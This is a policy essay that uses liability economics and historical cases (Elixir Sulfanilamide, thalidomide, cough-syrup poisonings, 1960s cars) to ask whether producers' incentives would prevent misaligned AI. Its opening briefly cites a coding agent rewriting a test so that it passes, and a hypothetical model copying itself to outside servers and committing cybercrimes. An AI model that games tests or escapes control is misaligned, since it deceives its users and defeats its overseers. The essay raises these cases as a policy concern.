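# Do producers' incentives prevent catastrophic defects? Evidence from drugs, cars, finance and aircraft, and what it implies for misaligned AI

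## Why paying for defects should make a firm prevent them

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train large models on text, code and other data, and sell access to them as assistants, programming tools and agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers shape a model's behaviour by rewarding some behaviour in training and discouraging other behaviour, rather than by writing it line by line, and the finished model may do things that nobody at the company wanted. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or shows behaviour, that its developer did not intend, without a user having asked for harm. A small case is a programming agent that rewrites a test in order to pass it, when its user wanted a working program. Researchers who worry about more capable systems are concerned about far larger cases, in which a system acts against the people running it and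 they cannot stop it.

People disagree about whether governments need to force developers to prevent misalignment. One common view is that they do not, because a misaligned system is a defective product and its maker pays for the defect. The same reasoning applies to any manufacturer. Makers of drugs, cars and aircraft, and banks that relied on models of their own risk, have long experience with catastrophic defects, which are faults that rarely appear but do very large harm when they do.

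### The argument and the people who make it

A misaligned system does things its customer did not ask for, so it is a worse product than an aligned one. Customers leave for a rival or demand a lower price, courts award damages, and investors value the company less. A developer that expects these losses will spend money to prevent them, even if no regulator requires it, as long as each extra dollar spent saves more than a dollar of expected loss.

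This argument does not extend to misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance by breaking into a hospital's computers. The product did what that customer wanted, so they have no reason to stop buying it. The hospital and its patients suffer third-party harm, meaning harm to people who neither bought nor used the product, so they have no business to withdraw from the firm. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore favour rules against misuse and still think that rules against misalignment are unnecessary.

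Some people who take the danger of misalignment seriously make a version of this argument to developers. They say a company that wants to win the race to general-purpose AI should spend much more on alignment, because alignment may decide whether it can release its system. The press, the public and governments would be unlikely to let a company release a system that many experts gave a 10% chance of destroying humanity. Even without that fear, few businesses would use a model throughout their operations if its developer could not promise that it would obey the law. Even if these obstacles were only fairly likely, a solution would be worth a great deal of money. This argument is about what developers have reason to do, and the people who made it also complained that developers were doing far too little. It also depends on governments and public opinion at least as much as on customers.

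In a dispute over whose values AI systems will reflect, one side argues that customers and regulators will shape those values far more than the personal convictions of the people who run AI companies, because a company that ignores its customers loses them to one that doesn't. This side may well be right, but it explicitly assumes that somebody has already solved the technical problem of making a system hold the values its developer chooses. Its argument therefore doesn't support the claim that market pressure will produce the solution.

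Decker, an economics blogger, makes the boldest version of this argument in *AI Alignment is the Default*, which compares alignment to aviation safety. Engineers prevent crashes one cause at a time, without a grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. When they find that metal fatigue brought down an aircraft, for example, inspections follow and crashes from that cause stop. They also test in advance, build in redundancy and watch for deviations, so they do not always have to wait for an accident. Decker expects developers to fix AI fault by fault in the same way, and thinks that theorising about systems that do not yet exist achieves little. He writes that "An aligned AI is simply a capable one", because the techniques that make a model more useful also make it do what people want. He worries much more about people directing AI to do harm than about loss of control.

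If Decker is right, a developer hardly needs a penalty, since it will fix misalignment in the ordinary course of improving its product. But in his aviation example "we mandate inspections", so the remedy for metal fatigue depends on a rule as well as the manufacturer's interest. He also says that only a company with market power can afford to delay a model to patch concerns, which suggests that the incentive weakens as competition grows. A reader replying under the post objected that when developers train a model to behave well, they cannot tell whether they have changed its goals or taught it which behaviour they expect.

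*What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) is an early statement of the opposite view. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published it in the week of July 2024 when Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud over an aircraft design flaw that had led to two crashes and 346 deaths. It argues that executives at AI companies probably mean what they say about safety, but that approaching launch dates tempt them to take shortcuts, which become habits. It concludes that corporate incentives do not ensure the best outcome for public safety and that AI needs binding rules. One case can show that incentives sometimes fail, but not how often. Boeing is also an awkward example to use in an argument for regulation, because aviation already had a regulator and the company withheld information from it.

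The defective-product argument fits best when misalignment harms the buyer. Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish the direct alignment problem of getting a system to do what its operator wants from the social problem, which also takes in other people's goals. Customers will pay for a solution to the direct problem but have much less reason to pay for a solution to the social one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. This is misalignment, but the victims may never have been the developer's customers.

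### How a firm pays

A firm can lose money over a defect through compensation, fines, lost sales, withdrawal of the product and a fall in its share price. These losses depend on different people knowing about the defect, and they occur at different speeds.

Compensation depends on the courts. Product liability is the legal duty of a maker or seller to compensate people injured by a defective product. For accidents in general, courts use two kinds of rule. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful he was. Under the negligence rule, he pays only if he took less care than a standard set by the court. Under either rule, the victim has to know what injured him, prove it and find it worthwhile to sue. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, did much to establish the economic theory of accident law. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) cites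 estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. He also gives a case in which the threat of a suit has no effect. Suppose a precaution costing a hundredth of the harm would certainly prevent it, but suing would cost the victim more than the harm did. The victim won't sue, so the firm has no reason to take the precaution.

Fines go to the state. They can be imposed only if the firm has broken a law and an authority is willing to act, and their size may have little to do with the harm. Lost sales require no court, but buyers must learn of the danger and have an alternative. Shavell points out that if customers knew every risk perfectly, they would pay less for risky products and firms would take the right amount of care without any liability. Courts matter because customers do not have this knowledge, and because even perfect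 knowledge would not protect bystanders, who were never going to buy the product.

Withdrawing a product costs the firm the sales it still expected, and it has already spent the money on development. Firms often have to decide while the evidence is incomplete, which gives them a reason to wait for more. The share price reflects all these losses, because investors estimate what the firm will lose in court, in fines and in sales, and pay less for its shares. Adding the fall in share value to those losses would therefore count them twice. But investors can react years before a court does, and they may lower their valuation of the firm by more than the direct cost if they come to doubt its other products.

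### The standard model

Economists call whatever a firm spends, in money or delay, to make harm less likely or less severe its care. Let *x* be the level of care and *C(x)* its cost. Let *p(x)* be the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *H* the harm if the accident happens. Society as a whole bears both the cost of care and the harm, so it does best where the sum of the two is lowest:

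*C(x) + p(x)H*

When a firm takes too little care, accidents happen that would have been cheap to prevent. Past a certain point, each further precaution costs more than the harm it avoids. The combined cost of precautions and expected harm is lowest where one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar, and at that level of care some chance of an accident almost always remains.

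A firm under strict liability that always pays *H* faces this same sum, so it chooses the same level of care. Shavell credits the economist John Brown with the proof, in 1973. A negligence rule leads to the same level if the court sets its standard at the best level of care. The firm then owes *H* only if it falls short of the standard, so it meets the standard and goes no further. This reasoning is the rigorous core of the claim that paying for defects makes a firm prevent them. It holds for harm to strangers as well as to customers, provided that the firm actually pays.

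Firms pay less than the full harm for two reasons. Victims may never trace the harm to the firm, or may fail to make it pay. Let *q* be the chance that they succeed. The firm may also be unable to pay for everything, however plain its guilt. Let *A* be the most it can lose. Its bill is then *H* or *A*, whichever is smaller, and it minimises

*C(x) + p(x) · q · min(H, A)*

The firm behaves as though the harm were only *q · min(H, A)*. If it can lose at most $30bn and expects to pay in half of all cases, it takes the care that would suit a $15bn accident, even if the accident would do $100bn of harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish two causes of this shortfall that they complain earlier writers had conflated: the disappearing defendant, who never comes to court, and the judgment-proof defendant, who comes to court but cannot pay the damages.

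A judgment-proof firm has too few assets to pay for all the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows how this weakens the incentive to take care. Someone with $30,000 loses everything whether he is liable for $30,000 or $100,000, so the larger liability is no worse for him. Under strict liability, a party with very few assets takes no care, and care then rises with assets. A negligence rule does better because a party who meets the court's standard of care escapes liability entirely, whereas under strict liability taking care only makes liability less likely. He therefore starts taking full care at a level of assets somewhat below the harm he could do.

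A shortage of assets can also lead a firm into a business it should stay out of. Shavell imagines an electricity company with assets of $100m considering a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. The company may build the plant because it can lose no more than $100m, and may then spend too little on safety. Under the negligence rule, even firms with ample assets have an incentive to do too much of a risky activity. A firm that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it does not count them when deciding how much of the activity to do.

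It is unclear what to count in *A*, because a firm that goes bankrupt loses its future profits as well as its present assets, and for a company with high expectations those profits may be worth much more. Trout draws on work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who found that the wish to survive can make a firm take more care or less. The firm may take even more care than the simple model implies if an accident is the most likely cause of its failure, but if it is more likely to fail from lack of profit, it spends less on care, which adds to the effect of being judgment-proof. A firm can also discount part of the loss in advance if it expects the government to rescue it or compensate its victims.

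### A worked example

Suppose a product has a 1% chance of doing $100bn of harm over its life, and its maker can cut that chance to 0.1% by spending $200m on care. Expected harm drops from $1bn to $100m, so the care is worth $900m to society, more than four times what it costs. Whether the firm spends the money depends on how much of that $900m of harm it expects to bear itself.

| What the firm faces | Most it can lose | Chance that it pays | Cut in the chance of harm, as the firm sees it | Gain to the firm from care | Buys care for $200m? |
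|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole harm, correctly estimated | $100bn | 100% | 1% to 0.1% | $900m | Yes |
| Limited assets | $30bn | 100% | 1% to 0.1% | $270m | Yes |
| Limited assets and uncertain liability | $30bn | 50% | 1% to 0.1% | $135m | No |
| The whole harm, with both chances put ten times too low | $100bn | 100% | 0.1% to 0.01% | $90m | No |

The firm with $30bn to lose bears less than a third of the possible harm but still pays for the care, and it would do so with anything above about $22bn at stake. A partial incentive can be enough when care costs little compared with the harm it prevents. So the fact that a company could never pay for the worst disaster its product might cause does not refute the argument.

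Liability no longer gives the firm enough reason to take care once it expects to escape paying half the time. Shavell gives the usual remedy for injurers who are hard to identify: divide the damages by *q*, the share of cases in which victims succeed. If they succeed in half, the court should double the damages. Here that would raise the bill from $100bn to $200bn, which would make no difference to a firm that has only $30bn. Better tracing of harm to the firm would work if it led the firm to expect to pay in about three cases out of four, because the firm would then buy the care. Switching to the negligence rule would not be enough. Meeting the standard would save the firm its whole expected bill, but at even odds of paying, that bill is $150m, which is less than the care costs.

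Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive if the insurer can observe how much care the firm takes. An insurer covering the full $100bn at cost would charge $1bn if the firm took no care and $100m if it did, so the firm would spend $200m on care to save $900m in premiums. The firm would probably not buy this policy voluntarily, because seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses it could never have paid anyway. The proportion is the same in Shavell's example of a man with $30,000 who faces a $100,000 liability. If the insurer cannot observe care, a fully insured firm has no money at risk and cannot earn a discount, and Shavell shows that compulsory cover may then leave it taking less care than it would without insurance.

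Delay also weakens the incentive. Suppose the firm with $30bn is certain to pay if the harm occurs, but any loss would come ten years from now. If the firm discounts future money at 10% a year, its $270m gain from taking care is worth $104m today, so it doesn't spend the $200m that care costs. A delay of four years would be enough to change its decision. At the same discount rate, care that prevents a loss ten years away is still worth $347m to society, so discounting alone doesn't justify skipping it. The firm skips it because it discounts the future and there is also a limit on what it can lose.

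The argument so far assumes that whoever decides how much care to take also bears the firm's losses. In practice a manager decides, and his losses differ from the owners'. *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* (Shavell, 1997) points out that the worst a company can usually do to an employee who causes harm is dismiss him, so employees may have too little reason to prevent harm even when the company has plenty. Suppose a manager's job is worth $5m to him over the rest of his career, and he would certainly lose it if the accident happened. The care reduces his chance of dismissal by 0.9 percentage points, which is worth $45,000 to him. If taking that care would delay the launch and lose him a $500,000 bonus, he has a strong reason to launch on time. The company can give him more to lose by paying him more than he could earn elsewhere, but Shavell considered this only a partial remedy.

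The accident may also come after the manager has left. Trout quotes John Downer, a scholar of catastrophic technologies, who notes that managers hold their posts for a few years and strategies have to satisfy investors every quarter, while very rare accidents happen on a much longer timescale. Share options align a manager's interests more closely with the owners', but they may make an early launch even more attractive if he can sell his shares before the defect shows.

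### Weak incentives and wrong estimates

The last firm in the table has enough incentive to prevent defects. It can pay for all the harm, expects to pay whenever the product causes harm, and correctly weighs that payment against the cost of precautions. It still doesn't take them, because it believes the product is ten times safer than it is.

A court cannot fix this by raising damages, because the firm multiplies any penalty by its own estimate of the risk. Damages would have to exceed $222bn before the care looked worthwhile to this firm, and the firm has $100bn. A richer firm might respond, but setting the right multiple would require knowing how wrong the firm's estimate was, and anyone who knew that could tell the firm instead. If a firm puts the risk at zero, no penalty is large enough to change its decision.

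A firm learns slowly from experience when accidents are this rare. Suppose a maker has sold thirty such products without a disaster. If the true chance of disaster is 0.1% for each product, it had about a 97% chance of a clean record. If the true chance is 1%, it still had about a 74% chance. The firm can therefore hardly tell from thirty successes whether a product needs the extra care, but people inside it will be tempted to take them as proof of safety. Trout cites research finding that people tend either to exaggerate very small chances or to round them down to nothing, to think themselves less exposed than others, and to judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. Older firms in industries that have already had a catastrophe tend to manage these risks better.

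However, a firm can act well without being certain of the true figure, as long as it takes that figure seriously. If the last firm in the table gave the higher estimate a one-in-seven chance of being right, its expected gain from care would rise to about $206m and it would pay for that care. This failure therefore requires the firm to be fairly confident in the wrong estimate. A large penalty also makes it worth paying for research that might expose the mistake, though the firm may not do so, because the results could delay a profitable product or later help victims in court. Insurers could provide an outside estimate. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks they are better placed than most firms to judge rare disasters, but he also reports critics' examples of insurers that underpriced risks to win market share or encouraged clients to hide information.

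The choice between penalties and rules depends a good deal on who knows more about the danger. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, listed four considerations in that choice: whether public authorities or private parties know more, whether firms can pay for the harm, whether they might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. If the firm understands the risk best, it makes sense to let it choose its own precautions and make it pay for the harm. If an authority knows more, a rule can require care that the firm would have thought pointless. Often neither knows enough. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that regulation falls short because regulators know too little about risks, that liability falls short because firms may avoid suit or be unable to pay, and that using both is generally best.

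A firm that knew of a danger but expected to avoid paying for the harm needs to face a larger or more certain bill, while a firm that did not know needs testing, or an outsider with better evidence and the power to make it act. The two are easy to confuse because both sold a dangerous product without paying for the precautions it needed. Four questions can help tell them apart in an actual case, whether it involves a drug, a car, a bank's risk model or an airliner.

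1. Did the firm stand to pay? This covers its assets and future profits, the chance that anyone would trace the harm to it, and how soon the bill would arrive.
2. Did it know of the danger? Internal memos and test results count for more here than what the firm said in public. There is also a middle position, in which the firm had warnings and chose not to follow them up.
3. Who inside it decided? An engineer may have known of the fault while the person who approved the product did not, and that person may have had a bonus or a deadline to think about.
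4. What ended the harm? If customers left or the firm withdrew the product in fear of the cost, its incentives worked, though perhaps late. If the harm went on until a regulator, a legislature or an outside researcher stepped in, they did not work in time.

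## Drugs sold without proof of safety, 1937 to 1962

In 1937 an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. The federal drug law of 1906 covered mislabelled and impure products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforced it, could not require evidence of safety before a drug went on sale, so patients relied on the maker's own incentives to be careful.

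### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was an early and very effective treatment for streptococcal infections. Patients had taken it safely for some time as tablets and powder. In June 1937, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, an antifreeze and industrial solvent that destroys the kidneys. The solvent made up 72% of the new product, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*.

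*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) tells the story from the FDA's side. Massengill's laboratory found the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance satisfactory, and the company sent out 633 shipments without anyone having tested the mixture for toxicity. A few simple animal experiments would have revealed the danger, as would a search of the medical journals, which had already published studies linking diethylene glycol to kidney damage.

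The first shipments left in early September. On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association that patients were dying. The association's laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and the association issued warnings through newspapers and radio. Many of the victims were children with sore throats. They were ill for one to three weeks, in great pain, and doctors had no antidote. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* puts the deaths at 105, and Akst (2013), in *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, counts 34 children among them.

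The FDA learned of the deaths on 14 October. Its inspectors found that Massengill already knew and had sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors, asking for the product back but not warning that it could kill. The FDA insisted on a second, stronger message and assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search. They read through thousands of order slips and questioned the company's 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after the Texas authorities had jailed him. Some doctors hid what had happened. One in South Carolina said that he had given the elixir to five people and that none had died, but an inspector found a bottle with the doctor's label on a grave, and four of his patients were in fact dead. Officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that Massengill had distributed, and those six gallons had caused all the deaths.

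The FDA had legal authority to recover the stock only because Massengill had called it an "elixir" rather than a "solution", Ballentine writes. "Elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this product contained none, so the agency charged the company with misbranding. Any penalty under the federal law was therefore for a wrong word on the label, and would have been the same if nobody had died. The firm's owner, Samuel Massengill, regretted the deaths but said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." Watkins killed himself. The company remained a family business until the British drug maker Beecham bought it in 1971, according to Oncozine's *A Therapeutic Disaster Results in Better Regulation*.

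Massengill had something to lose, because selling poison was bad for business and doctors traced the deaths to its product within about five weeks. The owner ran the firm himself, so no manager was risking other people's money. The company did not know of the danger, although it could have found out at little expense. Most likely, nobody there thought of the solvent as a risk at all, which makes Massengill similar to the firm in the worked example that had plenty at stake but badly underestimated the chance of disaster. Doctors, chemists and the FDA ended the harm. The company's own recall started early, but its wording gave druggists little reason to hurry.

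Congress had been arguing for years about replacing the 1906 law, and the deaths hastened the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. A company now had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The act also required labels to name the active ingredients and raised penalties, according to EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths*. The default still favoured the seller, because an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected within sixty days.

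### Thalidomide

Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, first made thalidomide in 1954 and began selling it in Germany in 1957 as a sedative and sleeping pill. Safety was its main selling point. Animals survived very large doses, which made the drug look far safer than barbiturates, the sleeping pills it was meant to replace. Grünenthal told doctors and pharmacists that it was safer than other sedatives and deliberately gave the impression that pregnant women could take it, according to *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia*. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* reports that company leaflets from 1956 openly recommended the drug to pregnant women. It reached more than 46 countries.

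The first warnings about thalidomide concerned nerve damage. On 31 December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* printed a letter from a doctor, Leslie Florence, whose patients had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking the drug for some time. The damage was sometimes severe and possibly permanent. Companies in Europe already knew about it. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the American government, recalled in her account for the FDA that European labels carried a warning, and that nerve damage was the main reason Germany had begun to require a prescription.

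The link to birth defects took longer to find. Babies were being born with shortened or missing arms and legs, and reports of malformed newborns went back to 1959. A dose that caused these defects had no visible effect on the mother except perhaps drowsiness, so even specialists in birth defects were slow to suspect a drug. At the end of 1961, the doctors Widukind Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia independently suggested that thalidomide was the cause. Grünenthal withdrew it in Germany that November. By the time it left the market in other countries, some 10,000 children had been harmed, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*, though *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* notes that nobody knows the true number.

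Kelsey remembered Grünenthal calling the link between thalidomide and the deformities a false association that could not possibly be due to the drug. She also described how the company had misled a researcher, H. Weicker, perhaps by accident. Weicker suspected thalidomide and wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen the same deformities. Only one, in Cincinnati, had. A letter from Grünenthal had given him the impression that the drug was on sale in the United States, although it was not. He reasoned that if thalidomide were to blame, cases would be appearing all over the country, so he dropped the idea. Kelsey found it hard to believe that the company was confused about whether the drug was on sale there.

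Grünenthal kept selling thalidomide after it knew about the nerve damage. It is much less clear whether the company also knew of the danger to unborn children. Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist who spent six weeks in Germany in early 1962, found that some of the affected children had parents who worked for the drug firms, which suggests that many employees suspected nothing. The drug had been found non-toxic in routine tests on rodents. But those tests could not show that it was safe in pregnancy, and the company had encouraged pregnant women to take it anyway.

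Grünenthal never paid for anything close to the full harm. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reports that nobody successfully prosecuted the company or any individual, and mentions claims that Grünenthal reached an agreement with the German authorities to end a criminal case. Survivors outside Germany received little from the company. Some sued local distributors instead, such as Distillers in Britain and Australia, and obtained compensation. Grünenthal apologised in 2012, about fifty years after thalidomide's withdrawal, without admitting liability.

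### Why the FDA held it back

In September 1960 Merrell, a drug company in Cincinnati, asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide. The agency gave the file to Kelsey, who had started work the month before, because her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy case. Kelsey found gaps in the application, and so did the chemist and the pharmacologist who reviewed it with her. The clinical evidence consisted of about thirty doctors' reports, most of them closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, which made their survival at high doses less reassuring. The FDA declared the application incomplete, and did so again when Merrell resubmitted it with more material.

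Early in 1961 Kelsey came across Florence's letter. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had seen it at about the same time but did not mention it in several telephone calls until she asked. He then travelled to Europe and reported that the nerve damage was not particularly serious and might come from poor diet. Kelsey was not persuaded. She reasoned that if a few months on the drug could injure an adult's nerves, it might also injure a foetus exposed to it for most of a pregnancy, though she did not foresee missing limbs. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and would not do another study, although it offered to print a warning on the label.

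Murray argued that with so many people taking thalidomide, any problem in pregnancy would have come to light. He was mistakenly treating a long run of sales as proof of safety. Children had already been born with deformities, but nobody had connected them with the drug. He was also in a hurry, because sedatives sold best at Christmas. The company had already missed one Christmas, and a second was approaching when the news came from Germany. Kelsey held the drug back because nobody had shown that it was safe, and she admitted she was very surprised when it proved so harmful.

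The 1938 Act allowed Merrell to give the drug away for testing. The company supplied more than 1,000 American doctors, and about 20,000 patients took it, at least 207 of them pregnant. In its instructions to salesmen, Merrell said that approval was almost certain and treated the trials largely as a way to make doctors familiar with the product. Many doctors were told not to worry much about keeping records, and many patients did not know the drug was unapproved. The FDA thought that thirty or forty doctors had it. Merrell warned only that smaller group in December 1961 and did not write to the rest until at least February 1962. The FDA then sent inspectors to every doctor on the full list. It learned of about seventeen deformed children born in the United States, and in about half the cases the mother had obtained the drug abroad. Kelsey thought there might have been others, as well as unrecognised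 miscarriages.

Congress had been fighting over new drug laws for five or six years when newspapers reported how widely Merrell had distributed thalidomide. Congress then passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 almost at once and unanimously. Makers now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well controlled" studies. Global Health NOW credits that phrase with a huge increase in the number of clinical trials. Patients had to consent before receiving an unapproved drug. Regulations issued in 1963 addressed Merrell's other practices. They required a company to send the FDA its reasons for thinking a drug safe before first giving it to people, to name its investigators, and to report alarming side effects immediately.

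### How good a test these cases are

These two cases are weak tests of whether producers' incentives prevent catastrophic defects, because neither firm had much reason to expect to pay an amount that matched the harm. The federal charge Massengill risked was misbranding. Thalidomide injured people years before anyone identified the cause, and most of the victims lived far from Grünenthal and its courts. A defender of producers' incentives can fairly reply that the remedy was to make such firms pay. Vioxx, a painkiller that a wealthy company sold decades later under much stricter laws, is a harder test of the argument.

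These cases are harder for a defender of producers' incentives to explain because the precautions would have cost so little. Massengill needed only to test its product on a few laboratory animals. Merrell could have collected histories of women who had taken thalidomide throughout pregnancy, which the FDA had said would help its case. Even a modest fear of lost sales and lawsuits should have justified either step. Neither company took it, which suggests that they thought there was nothing to find. If so, higher damages might have changed little. In Merrell's defence, concern about what drugs might do to a foetus was quite new in 1960, as Kelsey herself said. Massengill had no such excuse, because the evidence against its solvent was already in print.

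Thalidomide also allows a rough comparison between countries. Grünenthal and its partners sold the drug across much of the world in the same years, but the United States, which required companies to show evidence of safety before selling a drug, had only a small share of the victims. This was partly luck, because the reviewer was new, the drug would have been approved automatically if she had missed a deadline, and a more accommodating reviewer might have approved it with a warning on the label.

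### What the 1962 rules cost patients

Requiring proof also harms patients when it delays a drug that works. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure this harm. He compared what the 1962 amendments saved patients by keeping useless drugs off the market with what patients lost because good drugs never appeared. Companies introduced about 42 drugs a year based on a new chemical between 1951 and 1962, but about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman attributed a marked reduction in innovation to the expense of complying with the law. Using estimates of how much new drugs were worth to patients beyond what they paid, along with experts' ratings of the drugs, he found that the losses greatly exceeded the savings. He concluded that the net effect was like a tax of 5% to 10% on everything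 patients spent on drugs.

The number of new drugs might have fallen even without the 1962 law. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies, and researchers may have already made the easier discoveries. Counting drugs before and after 1962 cannot separate these causes from the law's effect, so other economists later compared the United States with Britain, which had different rules.

A more important reply, for the question of incentives, is that Peltzman estimated the effect of requiring proof that a drug works. The requirement to show that a drug is safe dated from 1938, and that earlier rule kept thalidomide off the American market. Peltzman's result therefore gives no reason to think that patients would have been better off under the law of 1937. It does count against the assumption that Congress responded sensibly to the thalidomide disaster. Proof of effectiveness would not have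 stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sleeping pill, and of the changes that followed, only the new rules on trials addressed what Merrell had done.

Peltzman's wider point, which has lasted, is that officials have a reason to be too cautious, because people can see the victims of a bad drug but cannot identify the patients who died for lack of a good one. Studies of this kind met an "exceedingly chilly reception" among policy specialists, according to an essay from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper, looks at two recent cases in which the FDA moved faster. Consumers gained when it became easier to bring cheap copies of existing drugs to market, even after allowing for some loss of innovation, and the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought benefits that the paper calls unprecedented. Both cases support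 quicker review, but in neither did the government leave safety to the manufacturers.

### The same solvent in the 2020s

Drug makers can no longer claim, as Massengill could, that they did not foresee the danger of diethylene glycol, yet the poisonings have continued. In Haiti at least 80 young people died in 1995 and 1996 after taking a syrup made with contaminated glycerine, as *Cough syrups* recounts, and Panama had an outbreak in 2006. In October 2022 the World Health Organization's (WHO) *Medical Product Alert N°6/2022* (2022) named four contaminated syrups found in The Gambia. Their stated manufacturer was Maiden Pharmaceuticals, of Haryana, India, and the WHO linked them to the possible poisoning of 66 children who had died. By January 2023 the WHO (2023) had reports of contaminated syrups from at least seven countries and of more than 300 deaths in three of them, mostly of children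 under five.

India had its own outbreak in 2025. Coldrif, a cough syrup made by the Chennai company Sresan, contained 48.6% diethylene glycol, against a permitted level of 0.1%, according to Scroll's *WHO warns against three contaminated Indian cough syrups*. The News Minute's *Madhya Pradesh HC grants bail to 2 in connection with cough syrup* reports that inspectors listed more than 364 manufacturing violations at Sresan. The authorities published this list only after children had begun to die. Hindustan Times' *SC rejects bail plea of doctor accused of prescribing cough syrup* (2026) puts the number of deaths linked to Coldrif at 26 and reports that India's Supreme Court refused bail to a paediatrician accused of continuing to prescribe it.

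Unlike Massengill, these companies were breaking the law, but they had reason to doubt that anyone would hold them to account. Maiden renamed itself CureClip in 2025 and has not answered a summons from a Gambian court where 19 families are suing it, according to The News Minute's *After 66 child deaths, a clean chit, and a ‘vanishing act’*. The obstacle to collecting damages from Maiden is its absence rather than a lack of assets. Digital Vision, another Indian company, stayed in business after investigators linked its syrup to the deaths of 14 children in Jammu and Kashmir in the winter of 2019–20. The News Minute's *16 kids dead, a Rs 574 cr ‘racket’* found that two more children died the same year and that nobody from the company had spent a day in jail by April 2026.

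Some firms have suffered real losses. Indian authorities stopped production at Marion Biotech, whose syrups the WHO had linked to 18 deaths in Uzbekistan in 2022, and later cancelled its licence permanently. But Hindustan Times' *"You should be charged with murder"* reports that the company was still contesting its summons to a criminal trial in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ordered it to appear. A penalty that comes years later, and only for some offenders, gives a maker of cheap syrup little reason to test each batch of ingredients.

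These deaths point to failures of regulation as much as of incentives. According to a WHO presentation on 22 contamination incidents between January 2020 and October 2023, the countries of manufacture had duly authorised the products. Their regulators had not made sure that anyone checked the contents. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Perazella 2023), a kidney specialist's commentary on the poisonings, describes drug oversight around the world as very inconsistent and sometimes even fraudulent. In 1937 the FDA had almost no legal power to act, but 239 of its staff went door to door until they had found nearly every bottle of Elixir Sulfanilamide.

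## American cars before the 1966 safety law

American carmakers of the 1950s and 1960s had far more reason than Massengill or Grünenthal to fear paying for harm from their products. General Motors (GM) was the world's largest manufacturer, so it could afford almost any damages, and most of the people hurt in its cars lived in the country where it made them. GM also had plenty of evidence of the danger. A fatal crash was unlikely for any one car, but crashes killed 49,000 Americans in 1965 and 1.5 million between 1900 and 1964, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022).

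The companies had long blamed drivers and roads for these accidents. They were often right, but a car's design also affected how badly the people inside were hurt in a crash, and carmakers paid almost nothing for that part of the harm.

### What the law made carmakers pay for

Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when a wheel with rotten wooden spokes collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and sold the car to a dealer, and it argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer. Cardozo (1916), writing for New York's highest court in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, rejected this argument. He reasoned that Buick knew a car with weak wheels would almost certainly injure somebody, and that the dealer was the one person unlikely to ride in it. Buick therefore owed a duty of care to whoever used the car, which included inspecting the parts it bought. A dissenting judge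 pointed out that none of the 80,000 wheels the supplier had already provided had proved to be made of bad wood, but the majority did not think this excused Buick from a simple inspection.

Other courts followed, and carmakers paid when a badly made part caused a crash. They could also act quickly on such faults. During the safety debate of the mid-1960s, GM recalled 1.5 million cars because slush could jam the accelerator. Time reported that GM had heard of only five cases and that the repairs cost $3m, or $2 a car. Senators were watching the company closely by then, so fear of lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the recall.

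Many injuries came from what safety engineers called the second collision, in which the people in a car hit its interior. A crash could drive the steering column into the driver's chest, throw a passenger against a metal dashboard, or burst the doors open and let people fall out. In these cases the car's design made the injuries worse but did not cause the crash.

Roy Evans died when another car hit the side of his 1961 Chevrolet station wagon. His widow argued that GM should have put steel rails along the sides of the frame, as some other carmakers did. In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (Knoch 1966), a divided federal appeals court held that GM had no such duty, because the intended purpose of a car did not include collisions. Judge Knoch wrote that GM knew people sometimes drove into water, but nobody suggested that it had to fit pontoons. He thought any requirement to make cars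 safe to crash in should come from the legislature. The dissenting judge, Kiley, noted that GM had advertised side rails on its 1959 Oldsmobile as "added protection against impacts on the body sides."

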